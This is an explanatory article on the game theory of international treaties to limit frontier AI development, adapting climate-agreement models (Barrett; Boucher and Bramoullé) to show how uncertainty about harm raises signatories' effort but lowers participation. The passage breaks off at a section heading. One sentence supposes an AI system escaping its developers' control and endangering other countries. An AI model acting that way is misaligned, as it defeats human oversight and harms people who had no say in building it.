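# How uncertainty about harm affects effort and participation in agreements to limit frontier AI risk

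## The treaty game when the harm is known

An international agreement to limit frontier AI risk would be a treaty whose members hold back on building the most capable general-purpose AI systems, because a serious failure of such a system could hurt people far outside the country that built it. Nobody knows how bad that harm would be, and experts disagree about how likely it is. Climate negotiators have faced similar uncertainty for decades, and most of the theory about how it affects treaties comes from economists thinking about climate change.

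*Providing Global Public Goods under Uncertainty* (Boucher and Bramoullé, 2010) contains the central result. When a treaty reduces a harm that all countries share, uncertainty about the size of the harm makes cautious members do more at any given membership, but it tends to reduce the number of countries that join. The comparison is with a world in which everyone knows how bad the harm is, so this section starts there. Even in that world, the prospects are poor.

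### Public bads and voluntary treaties

A public good is one that a country can use without leaving less for others, and that nobody can be excluded from using. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, give a stable climate, the eradication of a disease and a low risk of world war as international examples. A public bad is a harm that falls on every country, whoever causes it. Carbon dioxide is an example, because a tonne emitted in one country warms all of them.

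A government that decides alone how much of a harmful activity to allow weighs the full benefit against only its own share of the damage, so it allows more than is best for all countries together. A state can correct this kind of problem within its borders with a tax or a quota, but no authority can impose one on all countries. Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (United Nations, 1980), a treaty creates no obligations for a state outside it unless that state consents. Nordhaus (2015) calls the voluntary nature of all international agreements the "Westphalian dilemma", after the 1648 peace that established the sovereignty of states.

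Signing a treaty does little to hold a country to it. Barrett (1995), in *The economics of international agreements*, a report for the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), points out that an injured country can take a treaty-breaker to the International Court of Justice, but nobody can make the offender defend itself there or accept punishment. Members can also withdraw, as Canada did from the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, when it found compliance costly (Harstad 2024, *On International Cooperation*).

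A treaty has to be self-enforcing, meaning it lasts only if each member does better by staying than by leaving, given how the others would respond. The obstacle is free-riding, because a country outside the treaty gets the full benefit of the members' restraint and gives up nothing in return.

Frontier AI fits this description reasonably well. The harmful activity is development, meaning the training and deployment of ever more capable systems, and it is valuable to the country that does it. The harm is a catastrophe that crosses borders, such as a system that escapes its developers' control and endangers countries that had no part in building it. Effort, in the theory, is how far a country keeps development below the level it would otherwise have chosen. If one country slows down, every country becomes a little safer, including rivals that have not slowed down themselves. Blomquist and colleagues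 describe this temptation to free-ride for companies and research institutions as well as for nations. They write mostly about the public good version of the problem, in which the parties supply something useful such as safety knowledge and safety practices, whereas holding back development is the public bad version.

### Risk, risk aversion and ambiguity

In economics, risk means that the odds are known but the outcome is not. A coin toss that pays 100 on heads and nothing on tails is a risk. Because the odds are known, we can calculate its average payoff, which is 50.

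A person is risk-averse if they prefer a certain payoff to a gamble with the same average. Offered a certain 50 or a coin toss that pays 100 or nothing, they take the 50, and they would accept somewhat less. Economists represent this with a concave utility function, which flattens as payoffs rise, so the second 50 adds less satisfaction than the first. If utility is the square root of the payoff, for example, the toss has an expected utility of 5 (half of 10 plus half of 0), the same as a certain 25. This person would swap the toss for any certain amount above 25.

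An increase in uncertainty means a wider spread of possible values around the same average. A toss that pays 60 or 40 averages 50, as does one that pays 100 or nothing. The square-root gambler values the first at about 49.5 and the second at about half that. A risk-neutral person, who cares only about the average, values them equally.

Ambiguity is a different kind of ignorance, in which the odds themselves are unknown. Suppose an urn holds 100 balls, red and black, in an unknown mix, and drawing a red ball pays 100. Computing the average payoff requires a guess about the mix, and two sensible people can guess differently. The chance of an AI catastrophe looks much more like the urn than the coin. The treaty models still start from the coin because it is much easier to reason about.

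Boucher and Bramoullé argue that countries are risk-averse about climate change and most other global problems. A long-standing view in economics is that a large country is roughly risk-neutral, because it can pool many independent risks across its citizens, so that bad luck in one place cancels good luck in another. But climate damage hits everyone in a community at once, which leaves little to pool, and it could take a sizeable part of the economy. The same argument seems to apply with more force to a global AI catastrophe, because the harm to one person would be even less independent of the harm to others.

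### Barrett's linear model

The most widely used model in this literature comes from the economist Scott Barrett. His *A Theory of International Cooperation* (1998) presents it as a choice between cooperating and defecting. Boucher and Bramoullé use a later version in which countries also choose how much of a harmful activity to carry on.

There are n identical countries. Country i picks a level of activity, e_i, anywhere from zero up to a cap called q_max, and its payoff is

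c × e_i − b × (e_1 + e_2 + … + e_n).

The first term is the country's benefit from its own activity, at c per unit. The second is the harm it suffers from all countries' activity, including its own, at b per unit. A country's effort is q_max − e_i, the amount by which its activity stays below the cap. For AI, c would be the value of a unit of development to the country doing it, and b would be the expected damage it does to each country.

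Two conditions on the numbers make this a problem that needs a treaty.

- b is smaller than c. A country that adds a unit of activity gains c and suffers only b, so on its own it always runs at the cap, whatever the others do.
- nb is larger than c. The same unit does b of harm to each of n countries, and that total exceeds what the unit is worth. All of them would be better off if all of them stopped.

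If the first condition failed, each country would stop on its own. Barrett thinks something like this happened with the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, because the benefit of a ban was so large relative to its cost that every industrial country would have wanted one even if no other country followed. Blomquist and colleagues raise the possibility that great powers might similarly supply some AI safety for their own sake, which would benefit the rest of the world. If the second condition failed, the activity would be worth more than all the harm it does, so there would be nothing to fix.

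The game has three stages. First, every country decides, independently and at the same time, whether to sign. Then the k signatories jointly choose their effort to maximise their combined payoff. Last, each outsider chooses its effort to maximise its own payoff. The game is solved backwards, starting from the last stage, because a country deciding whether to sign will think ahead to what its signature would change.

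The last stage is already done. Outsiders run at q_max, because b is below c.

In the second stage, each unit of activity by a signatory gives that country a benefit of c and does b of harm to each of the k signatories, or kb in total. It also harms outsiders, but the signatories ignore this because they maximise only their own combined payoff. As long as kb is less than c, the group gains from the activity, so a treaty with fewer than c/b members changes nothing. With more than c/b members, the group loses on every unit, and every member makes the full effort by stopping altogether. Members don't settle on partial restraint because payoffs are linear, so if the first unit of restraint is worthwhile, so is the last.

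In the first stage, a treaty is stable if no signatory gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining. Suppose the number of members, k, is the smallest whole number at or above c/b, which is just enough for them to act.

- A member who stays has no activity of its own and suffers from the n − k outsiders, for a payoff of −(n − k)b × q_max. If it leaves, the remaining k − 1 are too few for restraint to pay, and everyone goes back to the cap. The leaver then gets (c − nb) × q_max. Staying is better by (kb − c) × q_max, which cannot be negative when k is at least c/b.
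- An outsider who joins gives up activity worth c per unit and spares itself harm of b per unit. The members were already doing all they could, so its signature buys nothing more from them. It loses c − b on every unit and stays out.

A treaty with more members than the threshold requires is unstable, because one member can leave without stopping the rest from acting, and it gains c − b per unit by leaving. In any smaller treaty, the members do nothing. Boucher and Bramoullé note that such an empty treaty is always stable and set it aside, as does everyone else. If c/b is a whole number, members at the threshold are indifferent between acting and not acting. If we assume that they act, exactly c/b countries sign.

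The treaty holds together because each member can foresee that if it left, the others would stop cooperating. They would do so out of self-interest, rather than spite or principle, because cooperation would no longer be worthwhile with one fewer member.

When a country stops its activity, the world loses c per unit and avoids nb in harm, for a net gain of nb − c. This gain is the same whichever country stops and however many have already stopped, so a treaty with k signatories captures k/n of the gain possible if all n countries stopped.

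### Five countries

Let there be five countries, with c = 10, b = 4 and q_max = 1. Both conditions hold, since 4 is below 10 and five times 4 is above it. The threshold c/b is 2.5, so the stable treaty has three members. The payoffs at each possible membership are these:

| Signatories | Effort of each signatory | Payoff of each signatory | Payoff of each outsider | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | −10 | −50 |
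| 1 | 0 | −10 | −10 | −50 |
| 2 | 0 | −10 | −10 | −50 |
| 3 | 1 | −8 | 2 | −20 |
| 4 | 1 | −4 | 6 | −10 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | – | 0 |

Without a treaty, each country gains 10 from its own activity and suffers 4 from the activity of each of the five, itself included, so each ends up with −10 and the total is −50. Two signatories would not stop, because each unit of activity brings in 10 and does the pair only 8 in harm. With three signatories, the harm to the group rises to 12, so all three stop. Each then gets −8 because the two outsiders continue. That is a poor result, but if a member left, the other two would resume their activity and all three would be back at −10. The outsiders get 2 each, and neither signs because a fourth member would get −4.

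The treaty raises the total from −50 to −20. Full cooperation would have raised it to zero, so the treaty achieves three fifths of the possible gain.

Outsiders do far better than members, so every country would prefer to be an outsider. Since the countries are identical, nothing in the model determines which ones join. Barrett observes that if countries decide in turn, the first ones all decline, and the last ones, seeing that the treaty will fail without them, all sign. A government would therefore benefit from announcing early and publicly that it will never join.

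The public good version of the example, in which each country contributes effort at a cost of 10 per unit and each unit is worth 4 to every country, gives the same answer. All the payoffs are higher by a constant, (nb − c) × q_max, which is 10 here. Each country gets 0 without a treaty. With a treaty, each of the three signatories gets 2 and each outsider gets 12. Adding the same amount to every payoff cannot change any country's choice, but this constant contains b, so it can matter once b is uncertain.

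### What moves the number

Membership depends only on c/b, so it falls as the harm grows. When the harm in the example rises from 4 to 6, the threshold falls to 1.67. Two countries are then enough to make restraint worthwhile, and only two sign, even though the possible gain has doubled from 50 to 100. Because greater harm means fewer countries are needed to justify action, the others can more easily leave the job to them.

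Conversely, if b stays at 4 but the activity is worth 18, the threshold is 4.5 and all five countries sign, but they gain a total of only 10 from cooperating. In Barrett's extreme case, each of 150 countries can make a contribution that costs it 149 and benefits every country by 1. All 150 sign, and each is better off by 1. Barrett concludes that, in general, countries can sustain worldwide cooperation through a self-enforcing treaty only when there is not much to gain from it.

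This seems hard to reconcile with the fact that nearly every country in the world belongs to the Paris Agreement on climate change. Harstad reports that the literature calls this mismatch the "Paradox of International Agreements". One reason for it may be that many large treaties require little. Barrett cites the political scientists Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, who argued that states comply so well with their treaties because they avoid ones that would require deep cooperation. Another reason is that some treaties carry penalties the simple model leaves out. The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, unlike the Kyoto Protocol, restricts trade between members and non-members, and Barrett credits the threat of these restrictions with deterring free-riders.

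### Repetition, cheating and foresight

The model is a one-shot game, whereas real governments interact repeatedly and could agree to punish any country that defects. Barrett argues that this would not sustain cooperation among all five countries, because the punishers would not carry out the threat. Suppose one country defects and then returns to cooperation, and the agreement calls on the other four to resume their own activity for a while as punishment. Each of the four gets −6 during the punishment, but 0 if they forgive the offence and go straight back to full cooperation. Everybody knows they will forgive, so the threat deters nobody. Barrett shows that a punishment the punishers would not want to renegotiate away can sustain full cooperation only if the number of countries is no more than c/b + 1. In the example that means at most three countries, the same as in the one-shot game.

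The model also assumes that signatories comply. Barrett defends this assumption by arguing that a cheating member can do nothing worse than behave as if it had left, so a treaty that can deter leaving can also deter cheating. Harstad disagrees, and his argument looks stronger for AI. Other countries adjust at once when a country openly stays out, but a member that cheats can expect them to keep complying until they notice. In the five-country treaty, a member's payoff falls from −8 to −10 if it leaves openly, but rises to −2 if it secretly resumes its activity, and stays there until somebody finds out. Barrett's argument therefore requires that members can see what the others are doing, which may be difficult when the activity takes place inside data centres.

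The analysis also assumes that a country thinking of leaving expects the others to stay. A more farsighted country would consider whether its exit might lead others to leave, and this can make larger treaties stable. The full treaty of five is still unstable. If one country leaves, a second has reason to follow, and the exits stop at three members. The first country to leave ends up with a payoff of 2, compared with 0 in the full treaty. If there were more countries in the world, a treaty of six would be stable on this reasoning, because one departure would lead to others until only three members remained.

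### When payoffs are not straight lines

The all-or-nothing behaviour comes from using linear functions, whereas most of the literature uses nonlinear ones. A common choice keeps the harm proportional to total activity but makes each further unit of effort cost more than the last, as it probably would in practice.

Barrett's FAO report works through a case with ten countries in which even outsiders make some effort, 40 units each, because the first units cost so little. Signatories do more as their number grows, making 80 units of effort each when there are two and 120 when there are three. With no agreement, every country gets a payoff of 3,800. Three signatories get 4,600 each, the same as one of them would get by leaving. A fourth country would get 5,600 by joining but 6,200 by staying out, so it stays out. The treaty raises the world's total payoff from 38,000 to 57,200, compared with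 200,000 under full cooperation. That is about 12 percent of the possible gain, whereas a linear treaty with three members out of ten would capture 30 percent.

In this version the treaty has three members, however harmful the activity is and however costly the effort. Harstad shows that the harm and cost parameters scale the gains from joining and from free-riding alike, so they cancel when a country compares the two. For other curves, the FAO report lists results from no signatories to every country in the world, depending on the shapes of the curves and the size of the parameters. Large treaties occur mainly where full cooperation would improve very little on no cooperation, as in the linear model. Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, helped to start this line of work and found that treaties can do little when many countries share the resource. Grabisch,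 Parilina and colleagues (2026), in *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation*, model countries joining and leaving one at a time. They report that the founding papers typically found two or three members. They also describe work on countries that differ from one another, which found large stable treaties made up mostly of countries that contribute little.

The linear model is cruder than these, but its membership depends on b, the harm per unit of activity, which nobody knows.

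## How uncertainty changes what signatories do

Suppose now that b, the harm one unit of activity does to each country, is either low or high. It equals b_L with probability p and b_H otherwise, and its average is b̄. Countries know these odds, but they learn the true value only after everyone has decided whether to sign and how much effort to make. Boucher and Bramoullé start by treating c, the value of a unit of activity to the country carrying it out, as certain. Their reason is that scientific uncertainty about climate change mostly concerns the damage and has little effect on the cost of cutting emissions. (They relax this later, and the results become less tidy.)

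In the five-country example, let b be 3 with probability 2/3 and 6 with probability 1/3. The average of b is still 4, c is still 10, and q_max is still 1.

The two conditions from the certain case must now hold for both possible values of b, so b_H is below c and n × b_L is above c. Outsiders behave as before, because even in the severe case a country acting alone gains c − b_H from each unit, and no amount of caution would make it stop. Uncertainty can therefore change only what signatories do. For now, their number is fixed at k.

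### Restraint as insurance

Take a treaty with two signatories. When everyone knew that b was 4, a pair did nothing. With b uncertain, each signatory faces these payoffs:

| | Mild harm (b = 3) | Severe harm (b = 6) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both run at the cap | −5 | −20 | −10 |
| Both stop | −9 | −18 | −12 |

Stopping leaves each country 4 worse off if the harm is mild and 2 better off if it is severe. The mild case is twice as likely, so stopping loses them 2 on average, and risk-neutral countries would carry on. But stopping also narrows the gap between the two outcomes from 15 to 9. Risk-averse countries may therefore still prefer to stop, just as risk-averse people often buy insurance even when the premium exceeds the expected payout.

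In general, if each signatory's activity is e, its payoff is

(c − kb) × e − (n − k) × b × q_max.

The first term is what the group's own activity does for each member, and the second is the harm from outsiders. The signatories choose e to maximise expected utility,

p × U(π_L) + (1 − p) × U(π_H),

where U is the concave utility function and π_L and π_H are the payoffs when b is low and high. If the best choice lies somewhere between zero and the cap, it satisfies

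p × (c − k × b_L) × U′(π_L) = (1 − p) × (k × b_H − c) × U′(π_H).

Here U′ is marginal utility, the extra satisfaction from a little more payoff. The left side is what a bit more activity adds if the harm turns out to be mild, weighted by the odds. The right side is what it takes away if the harm turns out to be severe. What the signatories do depends on how many of them there are:

- If k is at or below c/b_H, activity does not hurt the group even in the severe case, and members run at the cap.
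- If k is between c/b_H and c/b̄, activity pays on average but hurts the group in the severe case. Effort can be zero, partial or full, depending on how risk-averse the members are.
- If k is at or above c/b̄, members stop altogether.

It may seem odd that members always stop once k reaches c/b̄, since activity can still benefit the group there if the harm is mild. Consider the very first bit of activity. On average, it brings the group nothing or a loss. It also does worst when b is high, which is when the outsiders' activity has left members poorest and extra payoff is worth most to them. If we weight each outcome by marginal utility, the activity therefore looks even worse than its average, which was already too low to justify it. (Formally, c − kb and U′ have a negative covariance, meaning that when one is high the other tends to be low.)

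When b is certain, members do nothing if k is below c/b̄ and make the full effort if it is above. Uncertainty can therefore only raise effort, and only when k is between c/b_H and c/b̄ (Boucher and Bramoullé, Proposition 6). In the example, that range runs from 1.67 to 2.5, so uncertainty can change effort only in a treaty with two members. A single signatory does nothing, and three or more make the full effort, however risk-averse they are.

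### A formula for effort

To calculate the effort, we need a specific utility function. The most convenient is U(π) = −exp(−Aπ), where a higher A means more risk aversion. It has constant absolute risk aversion, which means that the amount a country would give up to avoid a given gamble does not depend on how well off it is. At A = 0.12, a country would give up about 1.4 to avoid a coin toss in which it wins or loses 5. At A = 0.2, it would give up about 2.2.

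With this function, the ratio of marginal utility in the severe case to marginal utility in the mild case is exp(A × gap), where the gap is the difference between the two payoffs. Every unit of activity anywhere in the world does b_H − b_L more harm to each country in the severe case than in the mild one, so the gap is (b_H − b_L) times the world's total activity. Substituting this into the condition for the best choice gives

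total activity = ln R / [A × (b_H − b_L)], where R = p(c − k × b_L) / [(1 − p)(k × b_H − c)].

The signatories in effect choose the total they are willing to live with. Outsiders account for (n − k) × q_max of it whatever the members do, and the members share what is left. Each member's effort is then

(n/k) × q_max − ln R / [A × k × (b_H − b_L)].

If the formula gives a negative number, effort is zero, and if it gives more than q_max, effort is q_max.

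With two signatories in the example, R is 4 and the formula for each member's effort becomes 2.5 − 0.231/A. At A = 0.12, the pair would accept total activity of about 3.85. The three outsiders account for 3 of that, leaving about 0.425 for each member, so each makes an effort of about 0.575. At A = 0.2, the pair would accept a total of 2.31. The outsiders alone exceed this, so both members stop their activity completely. Members make no effort if A is below about 0.092 and full effort if it is above about 0.154.

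Partial effort never occurs in the linear model when b is certain. It can occur here because each cut narrows the gap between the good and bad outcomes, which makes the next cut less valuable as insurance. The benefit to members can be small. At A = 0.12, running at the cap is worth the same to each member as a certain payoff of −13.23, and their chosen effort raises this only to −13.07.

### Wider spreads and more cautious countries

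Boucher and Bramoullé then ask what happens when uncertainty grows. They widen the spread between b_L and b_H while keeping the average the same, and find that signatories never reduce their effort in response (Proposition 7). Greater risk aversion has the same effect (Proposition 8). Here is the effort of each of two signatories in the example for several spreads, all with an average of 4 and a probability of 2/3 for the mild case:

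| Mild b | Severe b | A = 0.05 | A = 0.12 | A = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3.5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 6 | 0 | 0.575 | 1 |
| 2.5 | 7 | 0.46 | 1 | 1 |

A small amount of uncertainty changes nothing. When the severe value is 5, a unit of activity does the pair 10 in harm, which equals its benefit, so restraint gains them nothing even in the severe case and has no value as insurance. Above 5, effort can rise quickly. In a simulation with 100 countries, Boucher and Bramoullé set the average harm so that c/b̄ is just above nine, which means nine signatories would do nothing if the harm were certain. Under uncertainty, their effort increases as the severe value rises.

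The reason for Proposition 8 is fairly simple. At the activity level that one group of countries considers best, the gain in the mild case exactly balances the loss in the severe case. A more cautious group gives relatively more weight to the severe case, because that is where payoffs are lowest. For them the loss outweighs the gain, and they cut back. (The appendix has the last inequalities of this proof the wrong way round, but the proposition is correct.)

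Boucher and Bramoullé explain both results through the variance of a signatory's payoff, a standard measure of spread. They print it as

p(1 − p) × (b_H − b_L)² × k²e²,

which leaves out the outsiders. The full expression is

p(1 − p) × (b_H − b_L)² × [ke + (n − k) × q_max]².

Both expressions rise with e, so cutting activity reduces the variance either way and the conclusion holds. The proofs also work from the full payoff. But when the pair in the example stops, the variance falls from 50 to 18, not from 8 to 0 as the printed formula implies. Members who stop still face all the risk from the three outsiders, and the last bit of restraint is still worth having as insurance. If the printed formula were right, stopping would make them perfectly safe, and that last bit would be worth almost nothing.

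### The risk from outsiders

Economists use the term "background risk" for a risk that someone bears no matter what they choose. For signatories, the background risk is the uncertain harm from outsiders' activity. With two signatories in the example, this harm is 9 for each of them if b is 3 and 18 if b is 6, even if they stop their own activity entirely.

The best-known result about background risk is in Gollier and Pratt's *Risk Vulnerability and the Tempering Effect of Background Risk* (1996). The paper describes a class of utility functions for which adding an unfair background risk, such as one that loses on average, makes a risk-averse person more cautious about any other independent risk. For example, someone with an insecure job might put less of their savings into shares.

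The treaty game is different because the risks are not independent. The same unknown b determines how much harm members do to one another and how much outsiders do to them, so a member's own activity does the most harm when the background loss is largest. With constant absolute risk aversion, an independent background risk has no effect on choices, because it scales expected utility by the same factor whatever the country does. If the harm from outsiders depended on a separate draw with the same odds, two signatories would cut back only when A exceeded 0.231. They make an effort at A = 0.12 and A = 0.2 only because the same unknown drives both risks.

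For AI, this means assuming that if advanced systems are hard to control, they will be hard to control everywhere. That seems plausible if the danger comes from a technical problem that all developers share, but less so if the danger is mainly that one government or company will be careless. If a signatory's own systems are safe, limiting their development does little to protect it from someone else's carelessness.

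Signatories also make more effort when outsiders are more active. If q_max were 1.3 instead of 1, so that each outsider did 30 percent more, two signatories with A = 0.12 would stop completely. When q_max is large enough, signatories stop as soon as k exceeds c/b_H, just as they would if they were certain the harm was severe. Boucher and Bramoullé prove this for countries whose absolute risk aversion stays constant or falls as they get richer. If it rose with wealth, countries left worse off by outside activity would be less cautious, and Boucher and Bramoullé suspect that the result might fail.

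### Contributing to something useful

In the public good version of the game, where countries contribute to something useful to all, uncertainty has the opposite effect and reduces effort. This is surprising, because the two versions are equivalent when b is certain. Each country's payoff is lower in the public bad version by (nb − c) × q_max, which is a constant 10 when b is fixed at 4. With b uncertain, it is 5 in the mild case and 20 in the severe one. Each of two signatories then faces the following payoffs:

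| | Mild harm (b = 3) | Severe harm (b = 6) |
|---|---|---|
| Public good, no effort | 0 | 0 |
| Public good, full effort | −4 | 2 |
| Public bad, no effort | −5 | −20 |
| Public bad, full effort | −9 | −18 |

In both versions, full effort lowers a signatory's payoff by 4 if b is low and raises it by 2 if b is high. In the public good version, the signatory starts from a guaranteed payoff of 0, so effort is a gamble that loses on average, and no risk-averse country would take it. In the public bad version, the signatory starts from an already risky payoff, and the same changes act as insurance.

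This happens because an outsider that contributes nothing to a public good leaves members no worse off than if the project did not exist. All the uncertainty in members' payoff, (kb − c) × effort, comes from their own contributions, and the more they contribute, the wider the range of possible payoffs. Members therefore do nothing until k exceeds c/b̄, and they are certain to make the full effort only once k reaches c/b_L, when contributing is worthwhile even in the worst case. Between those points, they would make the full effort under certainty, but under uncertainty they may make all or only part of it, depending on how risk-averse they are (Proposition 1). Effort falls or stays the same when uncertainty grows (Proposition 2) and when countries become more risk-averse (Proposition 3).

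In the example, c/b_L is 3.33, so in this version uncertainty affects a treaty with three members. If all three contribute in full, each loses 1 with probability 2/3 and gains 8 with probability 1/3. The average gain is 2, so risk-neutral countries would contribute in full. At A = 0.12 all three still do, but at A = 0.2 each contributes only 0.77. An extra member can lead the others to contribute less, because it increases the spread of returns from a contribution as well as the average. Boucher and Bramoullé find that under constant absolute risk aversion, effort per member can rise, fall and then rise again as the treaty grows.

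Boucher and Bramoullé believe they were the first to notice that the two versions of the model give different results. In the abstract of an earlier draft, *Risk Aversion and International Environmental Agreements* (2007), they report only lower effort and warn that reducing uncertainty may hurt cooperation. In the published paper, they conclude the reverse for emissions. The choice between the two versions of the model looks like a matter of bookkeeping, so someone could easily pick the wrong one.

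The labels "public good" and "public bad" can mislead for AI as well. Boucher and Bramoullé's example of an uncertain public good is the international project to build an experimental fusion reactor. If the project fails, the countries that funded it lose only the money they put in. Joint research on AI safety is also a public good in the ordinary sense. But if its purpose is to reduce the harm from systems that countries are building anyway, its funders already face a risk, and the research is worth most to them when that harm is severe, so the insurance logic of the public bad version fits it better.

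### Countries acting alone

Uncertainty can encourage restraint even without a treaty. *Can Uncertainty Alleviate the Commons Problem?* (Bramoullé and Treich, 2007) models countries that each choose their own emissions. The damage can grow faster than total emissions, so a country acting alone has a reason to stop short of a cap. In the model, risk-averse countries emit less when the damage is uncertain than when it is certain. The proof uses the covariance argument from Proposition 6. Emitting a little more does the most harm when damage is severe, which is when countries are poorest and feel the loss most.

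Uncertainty lowers the amount each country wants to emit at any given level of emissions by the others. Emissions in equilibrium fall too, even though a country that cuts its emissions gives the others room to increase theirs. The linear treaty game lacks this effect only because b_H is below c. If the severe harm were large enough that a country's own activity did it more damage than good, a sufficiently cautious country might hold back without any treaty.

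Bramoullé and Treich are less certain about what happens when an existing risk gets bigger. Economists use the term prudence for a tendency to value extra certain income more when facing more risk. Emitting provides certain income, so a prudent country has a reason to emit more as uncertainty grows, which can work against its wish to limit the damage. Emissions always fall, however, for one important kind of risk, where damage is either low or catastrophic and the catastrophe becomes rarer but worse while average damage stays the same. In their simulations with two countries, each emits 0.25 when the damage is certain. Under uncertainty they emit less, and emissions keep falling as the probability of catastrophe goes from 1 in 2 to 1 in 82. Boucher and Bramoullé's treaty model also allows only two values of b, and they warn that the effect of greater risk may become ambiguous with more values.

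The result also depends on other assumptions. Restraint has to reduce the uncertain part of the loss, because if that part is the same whatever countries emit, they emit as much as before. Countries also have to be risk-averse about the damage itself. Many climate models subtract expected damage from the utility of emitting, which makes countries risk-neutral about damage, so uncertainty has no effect in those models.

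The effect of uncertainty also depends on who faces it. Bramoullé and Treich consider two countries with the same average damage, where one knows its damage exactly and the other doesn't. The uncertain country cuts its emissions, the other increases its own in response, and this continues until the uncertain country emits nothing. Total emissions are the same as if both countries had been certain. A cautious country that restrains itself next to a confident rival may therefore make itself worse off without achieving anything.

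When both countries face the same risk, the benefit of the extra restraint can outweigh the harm from uncertainty. In all of Bramoullé and Treich's simulations, countries acting alone were better off when damage was uncertain than when it was certain. But uncertainty makes countries worse off under full cooperation, so if it makes them better off when they act alone, they have less to gain from an agreement.

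## How uncertainty changes who signs and what the treaty achieves

The analysis so far has treated the number of signatories as fixed. But governments choose whether to sign, and each has to consider what the others would do if it stayed out. Two countries that would do nothing to limit frontier AI if they knew how much harm it would cause may restrain development as insurance when they don't know. A third country that can count on their restraint then has less reason to join.

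### The third member's decision

When everyone knew that b was 4, the stable treaty in the five-country example had three members. Nobody left, because the remaining two would have gone back to the cap. Now let b be 3 or 6 again, with an average of 4, and suppose three countries have signed. A member that stays stops its own activity and suffers from the activity of two outsiders. What it gets by leaving depends on how much effort the remaining pair would make, which in turn depends on their risk aversion, A:

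| Choice of the third member | Mild harm (b = 3) | Severe harm (b = 6) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | −6 | −12 | −8 |
| Leave, and the pair does nothing (A = 0.05) | −5 | −20 | −10 |
| Leave, and each of the pair makes an effort of 0.575 (A = 0.12) | −1.6 | −13.1 | −5.4 |
| Leave, and the pair stops completely (A = 0.2) | 1 | −8 | −2 |

At A = 0.05, leaving lowers the country's average payoff and makes its severe case much worse, so it stays. At A = 0.2, the other two countries stop their activity whether or not the third stays, so the third gains 7 or 4 by leaving and resuming its own.

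The decision is closer in the intermediate case, A = 0.12. Compared with staying, leaving makes the country slightly worse off if the harm is severe but about 4.4 better off if it is mild, which is twice as likely. The country leaves because it values leaving the same as a certain payoff of −7.33, compared with −8.51 for staying.

The remaining pair is stable. If one of them left, everyone would run at the cap, which is worse for the leaver than staying in the pair, though only slightly at A = 0.12. Since each unit of activity costs the five countries 10 on average, the results are these:

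| Risk aversion | Signatories | Effort of each | Total effort | Total expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A = 0.05 | 3 | 1 | 3 | −20 |
| A = 0.12 | 2 | 0.575 | 1.15 | −38.5 |
| A = 0.2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | −30 |

The first row is the same as when b was certain. In the other two, caution makes a pair of countries do more than they otherwise would, so a third country stays out of the treaty and the world is worse off on average.

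The third member stays if the other two would make only a little effort without it. It leaves when A reaches about 0.113, where each of the other two would make an effort of about 0.45. The total expected payoff then falls from −20 to about −41. It recovers as A rises further, but only to −30.

### Why membership can only fall

Boucher and Bramoullé prove that, in the public bad version of the model, uncertainty never raises participation for any risk-averse utility function (Proposition 9). A stable treaty always exists, and it has at least c/b_H members and fewer than c/b̄ + 1.

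- With c/b_H members or fewer, nobody makes an effort, so any treaty that achieves something must be larger.
- With c/b̄ + 1 members or more, one country can leave and the rest will still stop completely, because there are still at least c/b̄ of them. The leaver gains c − b per unit of activity whether b is low or high, so it leaves.
- Between these limits, take the smallest group that would make any effort. With one member fewer, everyone would run at the cap. The group could have chosen the cap too, and it chose something else, so its members must be better off than with no treaty. The last country needed to form the group therefore wants to join. Others may follow, but joining has to stop being worthwhile before membership reaches c/b̄ + 1, and the treaty is stable where it does.

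When b is certain, membership is the smallest whole number at or above c/b̄. This is also the largest whole number that Proposition 9 allows, so uncertainty can lower membership but not raise it.

In this model, uncertainty therefore cannot raise total effort above its level under certainty. Under certainty, every member of the stable treaty already stops completely, and uncertainty cannot add members. The extra effort described in the last section appears only in treaties that are too small to be stable when the harm is known.

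Ulph, Pintassilgo and Finus (2018), in *Uncertainty, Learning and International Environmental Agreements*, use a nearly identical model and reach the same conclusion about participation. They suggest that risk-averse countries "shy away from the commitment" of membership, but this doesn't fit the mechanism. In the example at A = 0.12, membership is the safer choice for the third country, whose payoff varies by 6 if it stays in the treaty and by more than 11 if it leaves. It leaves because it can get most of the benefit without making the effort that membership requires.

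Whether greater risk aversion raises or lowers participation depends on whether effort makes members' payoffs more or less variable. In *International Environmental Agreements with Endogenous or Exogenous Risk*, Hong and Karp (2014) state that when countries cannot affect the odds, greater risk aversion lowers participation or leaves it unchanged if and only if cutting emissions reduces the variance of income.

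### A small chance of severe harm

Membership can fall a long way. When outsiders are active enough for any group larger than c/b_H to stop completely, the number of members in the stable treaty is the smallest whole number above c/b_H, and no other treaty whose members make any effort is stable (Proposition 10). This number doesn't depend on the average harm or the odds, so a severe case can determine how many countries sign even if it is quite unlikely.

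One of Boucher and Bramoullé's simulations has 100 countries, with c = 1,000, an average b of 111 and a mild value of 90. If b is certain, c/b̄ is just above 9 and ten countries sign. If b is uncertain and its severe value is 450, the chance of severe harm must be about 6 percent to keep the average at 111. But c/b_H is now 2.2, so if countries are cautious enough and outsiders active enough, only three sign. On average, the treaty then captures 3 percent of the possible gain from cooperation, down from 10 percent.

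Three members are cautious enough to stop completely only if an extra unit of payoff is worth at least 34 times as much to them in the severe case as in the mild one. (This comes from setting the members' own activity to zero in the last section's condition for the best choice.) Whether such a high ratio is realistic depends on how bad the severe case is. Economists often assume constant relative risk aversion, which means that a country would give up the same share of its income to avoid a gamble over a given share of its income, however rich it is. If relative risk aversion is 2.5, the severe case has to leave the country about a quarter as rich as the mild one. If it is 5, half as rich is enough. Ordinary pollution rarely does that much damage, but a catastrophe could. With less at stake, membership would end up between three and ten.

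More outside activity has the same effect as greater caution because it widens the gap between the mild and severe cases. With constant absolute risk aversion, doubling q_max changes membership exactly as doubling A would. For AI, q_max is how far a country would push development if nothing held it back. If q_max rises and the dangers of development remain just as uncertain, the model predicts that fewer countries will be in a treaty and that those members will be readier to stop.

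### Effort drops, then recovers

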